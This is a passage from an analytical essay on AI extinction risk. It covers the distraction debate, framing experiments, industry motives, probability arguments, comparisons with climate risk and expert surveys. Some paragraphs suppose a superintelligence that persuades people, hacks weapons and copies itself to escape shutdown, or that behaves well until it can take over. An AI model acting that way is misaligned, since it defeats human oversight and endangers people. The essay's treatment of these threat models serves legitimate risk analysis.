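| Superintelligence statement, autumn 2025 | None in the demand itself | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it |

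The most severe wording in the table goes with one of the vaguest requests. The 2025 demand, which has more than 134,000 signatories, is much more drastic than a pause, but someone who fears mass unemployment or a dictatorship could also sign it without believing that AI threatens human extinction.

### The distraction argument

Complaints that such warnings distract people are older than either letter of 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which draws on earlier interviews, experts already worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing issues. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The most careful version came that summer from three academics and a Google vice president, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*.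 Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments, researchers and the public have limited money and attention.
2. Making extinction by AI a global priority would use some of both.
3. Some of what it used would otherwise go to present harms, such as mass surveillance, biased decisions and disinformation.
4. Those harms are real, while extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, so the trade would be a bad one.

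The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is an empirical claim that could be false, because the attention might come from subjects unrelated to AI, or interest in one danger of a technology might increase interest in the others. The fourth depends on the probability of extinction, which the two sides disagreed about. Someone who believed the chance was one in ten would think some distraction was justified.

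In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use articles and interviews to reconstruct a different version of the argument. In this version, talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, and leads technology executives to dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation, companies to steer discussion towards the future, and politicians to legislate for future systems. The conclusion is that, if these effects exist, such talk distracts from present harms.

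For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing dangers down. They also find little sign that politicians had turned their attention to future risks. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

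They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased or toxic material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about a rogue superintelligence. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so their verdict isn't neutral, although readers can check each step themselves. The larger weakness is that their reconstruction of Richards and colleagues' argument omits the premise about limited attention, so refuting the four effects leaves much of that argument unanswered.

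Another criticism is about whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that people shouldn't dismiss existential risks entirely, but asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries put those risks first. It points to misinformation in Kenya that predates large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The island states made a similar complaint about climate change, but with AI, the people already in danger want the world to talk less about extinction.

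### What warnings do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

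In the first study, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up probability with severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three questions in the third study. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Its last column shows how easily chance could produce such a difference, after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

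| What participants rated | Study | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
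| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible, although the evidence was weaker when the third study repeated the capability question on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

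One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found no such fall, so the second result was probably a fluke, but the experiments don't rule out a small effect.

The experiments also test only part of the argument. Participants could rate both bias and extinction highly because one rating didn't limit the other, but a parliament has a limited number of days. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and then gives three of them to extinction. Present harms lose three hearings, even though members may worry about bias as much as before. If the same warnings instead persuade the committee to hold twenty hearings, with fourteen on present harms, then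 present harms gain four. Participants' responses to five headlines can't show which of these would happen. Hoes states the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### What happened to agendas and money

The evidence on institutions is thinner, and most of it dates from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Swoboda and colleagues cite data showing that online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and that foundations kept funding organisations concerned with present harms. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League,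 which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year.

The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable only if heads of government give the other processes comparable attention.

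Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making, also sees a change in official language. He writes that documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

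This shows that the wording reached a very senior official quickly. To show that it weakened the Act, we would need evidence that she would otherwise have defended the stricter rules. Worries about competitiveness could have had the same effect. A House of Lords committee did not follow her. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it couldn't rule out catastrophe.

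ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything about AI at about the same time as the warnings appeared, which complicates all these before-and-after comparisons. Present harms clearly stayed on the agenda, but the comparisons can't rule out that these harms would have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### A warning from the people selling the product

Critics conclude that the extinction statement is a kind of marketing and that the public should discount it, because chief executives of AI companies signed it. These companies profit if investors believe that their products are immensely powerful, and if politicians worry about future machines and leave present ones alone.

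Kayser-Bril compares the AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by exaggerating a future harm so that present ones look small. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe it. He doubts that they planned this together, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a public warning in September 2026, many people read a senior colleague's supporting post as a blunder or as "fear marketing" ahead of the company's sale of shares.

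The history counts against the idea that companies invented the claim. Bostrom described the danger in 2002, before OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic existed, and many academics with no product to sell have since endorsed the claim. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely. Swoboda and colleagues add that a company trying to avoid regulation would be taking a risk by telling politicians that its product might kill everyone. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be odd if the company wanted to advertise danger.

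A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it affects how much anyone should trust the person making it. An executive's signature is weak evidence that AI could cause extinction, because the executive may gain from saying so. The same caution applies to some critics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema article, is a Google vice president, and Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he dismissed speculative predictions.

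The argument about closed markets is more convincing than the one about hype. Richards and colleagues observe that restricting the open release of models makes sense if the danger is an autonomous AI that spreads beyond anyone's control. But such restrictions could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a government licence for makers of the most advanced models, a rule that a large company can satisfy more easily than a small one. Meta, which was letting outsiders download its models, had the most to lose from limits on open release, and its leaders did not sign the extinction statement. These positions match the companies' commercial interests, although Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, also rejected the warnings on scientific grounds. A licensing rule can protect the public even if it also helps established companies, so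 whether a particular licence is justified depends on the danger and on how the rule is written.

### Probabilities without a precedent

Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often such machines lead to disaster, and any probability must come from judgement. Richards and colleagues think the case for putting AI extinction risk first therefore rests on the size of the loss, much as Pascal's wager does. Pascal argued that the chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however doubtful God's existence. Similarly, if extinction counts as an infinite loss, it outranks every other problem at any probability above zero. Richards and colleagues reply that nobody sets priorities this way. Societies spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, even though large ones have struck before.

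Richards and colleagues also reject the argument from evolution, sometimes used in place of a historical record, that intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants contributed to a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period, and many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than plants. Species that destroy others do so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI depends on people for its chips, electricity and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. People could stop at each step towards such an economy.

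Swoboda and colleagues doubt that most of these checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could persuade people to help it, earn money in financial markets, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone turned it off. They find the decision whether to build a superintelligence a more promising checkpoint, but it works only if developers recognise a dangerous system in advance and all of them refrain from building it. No leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023. Their reply is persuasive about a machine that already has all these abilities, but less so about the weaker systems that would come first, whose failures might alarm people in time.

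The philosopher Huw Price defends taking the risk seriously without relying on infinities. His principle in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. There had been too few launches to calculate a reliable figure, but the managers still had to decide whether to launch.

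Price suggests the acceptable risk from AI should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. A one-in-100 chance amounts to 80 million, without counting future generations. Price accepts that the principle would forbid almost everything if people applied it to any imaginable disaster. He says AI is different because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

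The critics distrust those probabilities, so the argument returns to judgement. The calculation shows that they need a strong case before anyone can safely dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show what to do about it. Mistaken precautions can do harm too, which is why Richards and colleagues ask whether people who believe the warnings would outlaw the chips or bomb the data centres. Their position is milder than their title suggests. They support some research on extinction risk and object only to ranking it with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One part of their case now looks dated. In 2023 they could treat many of the feared abilities as distant, but by September 2026 Axios was reporting great advances within a single year in autonomy, cyber capability and AI's capacity to speed up AI research.

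Swoboda and colleagues examine a further objection, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation. On this view, society should correct those failings and needn't spend much on superintelligence. But if every careless decision about AI counts as a human failing, the premise is true of any technology and gives no guidance on what to do. If the failings are more specific, people may have to study the extreme scenarios to discover which ones matter.

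### "Catastrophic" or "existential"?

People who fear AI also disagree about wording. Some prefer to speak of avoiding catastrophes, because the word sounds more plausible to outsiders and doesn't require proof that everyone would die. They add that an AI unable to cause a large disaster probably couldn't cause extinction either, so the same safety work would often cover both.

Others think the milder word, "catastrophe", hides what they are afraid of. They argue that in ordinary speech a bank that loses $500 million has suffered a catastrophe, so anyone who means something worse should at least say "global catastrophe". They also doubt that lesser disasters would serve as a warning, because a capable AI with bad goals might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Some of them accused Anthropic of writing about "catastrophic" risks in its papers while not mentioning extinction.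 The accusation fits the company's leaders less well, since its chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the head of one of its safety teams wrote in 2026 that "AI could kill all humans".

"Extinction" can also misdescribe what people fear from AI. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without better safeguards. If that happened, he wrote, "most people could die". In Ord's sense, a permanent loss of control could be existential even if nobody died. Swoboda and colleagues propose to reserve "existential" mainly for extinction because most of the public debate is about that. Their definition would exclude a takeover that people survived.

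An advocate's choice between "extinction" and "catastrophic" is partly tactical. "Extinction" is clear and hard to ignore, but a critic can defeat the claim by arguing that some people would survive. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, yet they accept that AI could play a part in millions of deaths, for instance through a flawed system controlling nuclear weapons. They would largely have agreed with an advocate who said "catastrophic" about the severity of the risk, though not about superintelligence as its cause.

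### Can present harms add up?

In the dispute over whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms, both sides usually treat the two as separate subjects. Hinton, for example, told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Some researchers question this division.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the organisers of the pause letter cited, argues that existing AI can make other existential dangers worse. It borrows the idea of a risk factor from Ord. A risk factor, like an extinction threat in Kemp and colleagues' sense, adds to the danger without having to cause the catastrophe itself. Even without a machine as intelligent as a person, for example, competition over AI could make governments less willing to cooperate, and disinformation could make it harder for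 them to respond to a crisis.

Kasirzadeh goes further and suggests that the harms of AI could themselves cause the catastrophe. She contrasts a "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve; a government that nobody trusts, for example, can't easily manage mass unemployment.

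Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, since each emission is minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries and scientists can measure it, whereas societies sometimes repair their institutions and nobody has a comparable measure of lost trust. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries during the decline, but the scenario is a thought experiment, and the step from a weakened society to a permanent collapse has the least evidence. Steel and colleagues found a similar gap in research on climate change and civilization.

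If she is right, some of the work that Gebru and her colleagues ask for, such as holding companies accountable for what they deploy, would also reduce existential risk. That would settle only part of the quarrel over distraction, because protecting elections and privacy would do little to stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The accumulative view also makes it easier to call a harm existential, since almost any serious social harm might contribute to a collapse. A speaker who uses the word this way needs to explain how the harm would spread and why people couldn't reverse it.

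## Why do some people call AI existential but not climate change?

Many people who use "existential risk" in its technical sense readily apply it to AI but hesitate to apply it to climate change. This is common among longtermists, who hold that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority and so worry most about losses from which humanity could never recover. Their best-known estimates come from Ord's *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's interests.

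Two later assessments gave climate change even lower figures. Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* (2022) reports research he did for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours removed climate change from its list of the most pressing problems in October 2024 and now ranks it alongside global health (*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 2024).

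| Source | Climate change, direct | Climate change, through other dangers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | About 1 in 1,000 this century | No separate figure here | About 1 in 10 this century |
| Halstead | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000, over all time | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 | Much higher than people commonly recognise |
| 80,000 Hours | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | Plausibly a single- or double-digit percentage this century |

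Ord, Halstead and 80,000 Hours all rank AI above climate change, but Ord's estimate of the direct risk from climate change is at least a thousand times that of 80,000 Hours. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Halstead and 80,000 Hours estimate the direct risk of extinction, while Ord also counts a permanent collapse.

The rankings also depend on factors other than danger. 80,000 Hours asks where one more person could do the most good, which counts against climate change because it already receives about $1.3 trillion a year. Both 80,000 Hours and Halstead want the world to spend more on climate change. Halstead asks readers to imagine that society spent a million dollars on the climate instead of a trillion, and says the other great risks are in roughly that position. His low estimate for climate change is therefore partly a result of the work people have already done on it.

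### Why extinction by heat looks so unlikely

The amount of fossil fuel people can extract limits how far they can warm the planet. Halstead estimates this amount at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, although some researchers had assumed 5 or even 10 trillion. Burning all the extractable fuel would most likely cause 7 °C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C. A runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus would require at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. 80,000 Hours estimates that burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would raise the level to only about 2,000, so people would run out of fuel first.

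This limit does not rule out the breakup of low clouds that Kemp and colleagues describe, which could add 8 °C of warming. In the models that produce it, the breakup happens at about 1,200 or 1,300 parts per million. Halstead considers this unlikely because emissions are growing more slowly than people once feared, though that slower growth depends on policy and technology rather than physics. He thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die if the clouds did break up.

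The second reason is that people adapt. 80,000 Hours considers a world 13 °C warmer, in which nobody could work outdoors in the tropics for most of the year. People could still move to cooler regions and design buildings for the heat. If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty major cities, but most land would stay dry. Tokyo sank during the twentieth century and coped with the equivalent of a four-metre rise in sea level.

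Halstead adds that the planet has been 17 °C hotter than now several times without losing all life. He acknowledges that climate change accompanied ecological disasters before the Cretaceous period, which began 145 million years ago, and suggests that this was because of the geography and ecology of the time. But the survival of some life is little evidence that billions of people could go on farming. These arguments are strong evidence that someone would survive extreme warming, but weaker evidence that the survivors could rebuild an industrial society.

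### Why AI might prevent recovery

For people who reserve "existential" for AI, the most important difference between the two risks is probably that a hostile superintelligence might look for a way around human defences, while rising seas don't respond to a new sea wall. If a superintelligence wanted people out of the way, it could anticipate their defences, search for survivors and stop them from rebuilding. A disaster that would otherwise be endurable in Bostrom's sense could then become permanent.

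It matters only if an AI could gain that much power and had a reason to keep using it against people. A researcher who studied how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change reported in Scientific American that doing so would be very hard, though not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. The argument from human resilience therefore applies to AI as well, at least to a single attack, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that stays in control for decades.

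### Direct and indirect risk

Climate change poses a direct risk if heat, flooding or failed harvests could themselves cause a catastrophe, and an indirect risk if they could contribute to one by helping to cause something else, such as a nuclear war. In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) argue that people who concentrate on direct risk have replaced a hard question with an easier one. They think "is climate change an existential risk?" is the wrong question.

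Beard and Kemp give three reasons. First, the danger is a matter of likelihood, so there is no yes-or-no answer. Second, climate change is many different impacts on different populations, and these impacts interact with other threats. Third, like *Climate Endgame*, they object to definitions that depend on humanity's potential. They would instead estimate the total risk to something specific, such as the human species or global industrial society, and ask how much climate change adds to that risk. The answer would depend on the state of the world, since they think a cooperative world might manage 3 °C of warming, while the same warming would be catastrophic amid wars and deep inequality.

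The indirect risks of climate change are hard to assess. Halstead tried to estimate part of them with a model of war between great powers. He thinks the most plausible route to such a war starts with damage to farming, which leads to civil conflict and then to war between states. He finds it hard to see warming as an important cause of a war between the United States and either Russia or China. He thinks it could more plausibly contribute to a war between India and Pakistan, but even there he expects other causes to matter more. He admits that hardly any research exists on many of the numbers he needed. Critics asked why he treated great-power war as the main indirect danger when societies could weaken in many other ways.

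Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the climate profile for 80,000 Hours, used a simpler calculation. He supposed a 1% chance of climate change causing a nuclear war and arrived at an indirect existential risk below 1 in 100,000, which implies less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a war would be existential. He thought the result "a bit small" but consistent with his published estimate of 1 in 10,000. In the online discussion of *Climate change problem profile*, a reader quotes another version of the profile that gives the estimate as 1 in 1,000. This tenfold difference shows that the evidence constrains these figures only loosely.

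### How much could climate change add?

Suppose all other existential risks this century total 10%, and the strains caused by climate change make each of them a tenth more likely. The total would rise to 11%. That increase of 1 in 100 is ten times Ord's figure for the direct risk from climate change.

Ord's framework allows for this, since climate change would be a risk factor. The disagreement is about how much it increases other risks. If those risks total 10%, each estimate of climate change's indirect risk implies a specific increase in them.

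| Indirect risk from climate change | Implied increase in the other risks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (Halstead's best guess) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (80,000 Hours) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the most Halstead finds plausible) | 1% |
| 1 in 100 (the example above) | 10% |

An increase of a tenth is a thousand times what Halstead's best guess implies, which is one part in ten thousand. Nobody has measured the true figure, but one part in ten thousand seems surprisingly small for something that could disrupt harvests and displace people on several continents.

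The example holds only if the other risks are really as high as 10% and climate change raises the largest of them. If they total 1%, raising them by a tenth adds only 1 in 1,000. Suppose they do total 10%, but nine points come from AI, and a hotter world makes wars and pandemics more dangerous without affecting AI. Warming again adds only 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for its direct risk. To add a full percentage point, warming would have to make an AI catastrophe more likely too, perhaps by leaving governments too distracted or hostile to agree on safety rules. It could also make one less likely, if a poorer world built AI more slowly.

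The 10% must also leave out the effects of climate change, or the calculation counts them twice. If an estimate of the other risks already includes the strain from warming, removing that strain would lower it from 10% to about 9.1%, so climate change would account for 0.9 percentage points instead of one. A person deciding what to work on should count only the part of this that cutting emissions could still prevent. 80,000 Hours argues that someone worried about nuclear war can usually do more by working on it directly.

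Other dangers have indirect effects too. Halstead expects a larger direct risk to have larger indirect effects, though some of his critics doubt that this rule is reliable. Even if climate change adds a full percentage point to existential risk, which would make it a major contributor, that is only a tenth of the risk Ord attributes to AI.

### Comparing a model with a judgement

Halstead's direct estimate requires great confidence that scientists have not missed a dangerous feedback. In the discussion of *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report*, a reader objected that his figure implies a chance of runaway warming below 0.001%, which seemed hard to justify given that models can be wrong. If there were a 1% chance that researchers have overlooked something important about extreme warming, and a 1% chance that what they missed would permanently end civilization, the combined risk would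 be 1 in 10,000, ten times Halstead's figure. Both percentages are invented, but anyone who accepts his estimate must believe that at least one of them is too high.

80,000 Hours replies that surprises should mostly cancel out, since some would make warming worse and others milder. It relies on the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity, which combines several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to share the same error. That is a good reason to trust the estimate of warming, but that assessment does not cover how societies would respond. Kemp (2023) also argues that the surprises have not been balanced, because many ecological threats look worse the more researchers learn about them. 80,000 Hours partly agrees that a given amount of warming now looks somewhat more harmful than it once did, although it thinks very high warming looks less likely. Ord wrote that he knew of no way warming could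 directly ruin humanity except through extreme greenhouse effects, but that an unknown one would not be astonishing.

The estimates for AI have a weaker basis than those for climate change. Climate researchers can compare their models with measured temperatures and the distant past, and only the last steps, from warming to the end of civilization, depend mainly on judgement, whereas nearly every step does for AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that people mostly discuss extinction by AI in "comparatively vague and a priori terms", and that few have described step by step how existing systems could become a catastrophic threat. 80,000 Hours uses the same contrast to defend its ranking. It says that because so much work has gone into modelling the climate, climate change is less likely than AI to prove much worse than expected.

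The lack of a model makes the hundredfold gap between Ord's estimates for AI and climate change unreliable, though it doesn't make AI safe. If his estimate for AI were ten times too high and the one for climate change ten times too low, the two risks would be equal. Errors that large are possible, but both would have to occur in those directions.

### How the US government's assessment compares them

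In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring federal officials to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND did the work for the Department of Homeland Security and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The law defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk more broadly as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

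| | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Main consequences | Makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous; could destabilise societies and take power away from people | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems; slower economic growth |
| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | 2 °C of warming is likely, and catastrophic locally or regionally but not globally; more than 4 °C has a chance below 1% but could be catastrophic |
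| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Good near-term temperature predictions; much uncertainty about hazards and tipping points |
| Response and recovery | "Not applicable" | Expand existing measures |

Willis and colleagues judge that the risk from climate change is growing, but they are too uncertain about AI to say with any confidence how much its risk is changing. They do not say which risk is greater. They give a lower chance of warming above 4 °C than Halstead, who put the chance of 4 °C at around 5% under the policies of 2022.

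Willis and colleagues write "not applicable" because they don't know what form an AI catastrophe would take, so the phrase doesn't support the argument that nobody could recover from one. They describe how, even without a hostile machine, societies might gradually hand critical infrastructure to AI systems until the accumulated harm caused a collapse. This resembles Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk, and it makes AI a risk factor in much the same way as climate change.

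The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), by contrast, puts climate change first among five of the biggest risks to humanity, followed by biodiversity collapse. It includes AI only for its use in military decisions.

### The extinction statement and the polls

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention climate change. It was only one sentence long and did not explain the omission. The organisers may have wanted examples that readers would associate with extinction, though the list did not exclude other dangers. One sympathetic reader thought the omission technically correct but politically unwise, because it might suggest that the people behind the statement didn't care about the climate. The 2024 letter with The Elders did mention climate change.

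Polls that ask people to choose between the two usually put climate change first. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any. An estimated 58% of British adults would name climate change, and 9% would name AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 Americans choose up to three causes from a list, and nuclear war came first with 55%.

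| Group in the American poll | Chose climate change | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 34% | 16% |
| Democrats | 56% | 12% |
| Independents | 33% | 18% |
| Republicans | 12% | 18% |

The parties differ mostly on climate change. The poll included only 286 Republicans, so AI's six-point lead over climate change among them may be due to chance, but the 44-point gap between the parties on climate change is not.

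In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), 80,000 Hours called some respondents' concerns "off base" and said that climate change was not very likely to cause extinction. But some respondents may have been naming the danger they found most serious or had heard most about.

The gap also shrinks when people don't have to choose between threats. In YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, a quarter of Americans said climate change was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. The two polls used different samples and questions, so the similarity is only suggestive. People who answer separate questions can worry about both dangers, whereas people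 limited to three choices must weigh AI against nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

Answers also depend on whether pollsters ask about concern or likelihood. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, nearly three times the share in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely. People can reasonably worry about an outcome they don't expect. It is harder to explain why a quarter of voters in Jain's poll thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not count it among their two most important issues.

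## What do surveys of experts show?

Ord, Halstead and 80,000 Hours each published the judgement of one person or a small team. Surveys collect such judgements from hundreds or thousands of specialists. Surveys about AI often ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field call a person's stated probability their "p(doom)". The best-known figure, a median of 5%, comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

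According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 each to take part. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

In one question, every participant was asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

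Each participant also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a time limit of 100 years to the basic version.

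| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. If nine researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

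The loss-of-control version produced the highest figures, even though it describes a narrower event. Any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by advances in AI, so the narrower event can't be more probable. Different people saw the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but two random groups should have given the broader event at least as high a number. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

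The lowest mean came from the only question that required respondents to assume extremely capable machines. It also required them to divide 100% among five outcomes, so any probability they gave to extinction left less for the others. The direct questions required only a single number. This difference in format may explain much of the gap between 38% and 51%, though Grace and colleagues did not test it.

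Other changes of wording had much larger effects. Participants' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when people first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

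In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace doubts that researchers made a similar mistake. Someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. That is a good reason to think 5% was not a mistake, but it doesn't show that most participants had a stable probability in mind before they saw the question.

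It is also unclear which outcome the 5% refers to, because the direct questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that participants may have assigned little of their probability to literal extinction, and that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some participants mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

The survey is now more than three years old. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2023, as it had been in 2016 and 2022, but the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development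 of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, though favouring a slowdown is not quite the same as feeling optimistic about one.

### Do the questions presuppose doom?

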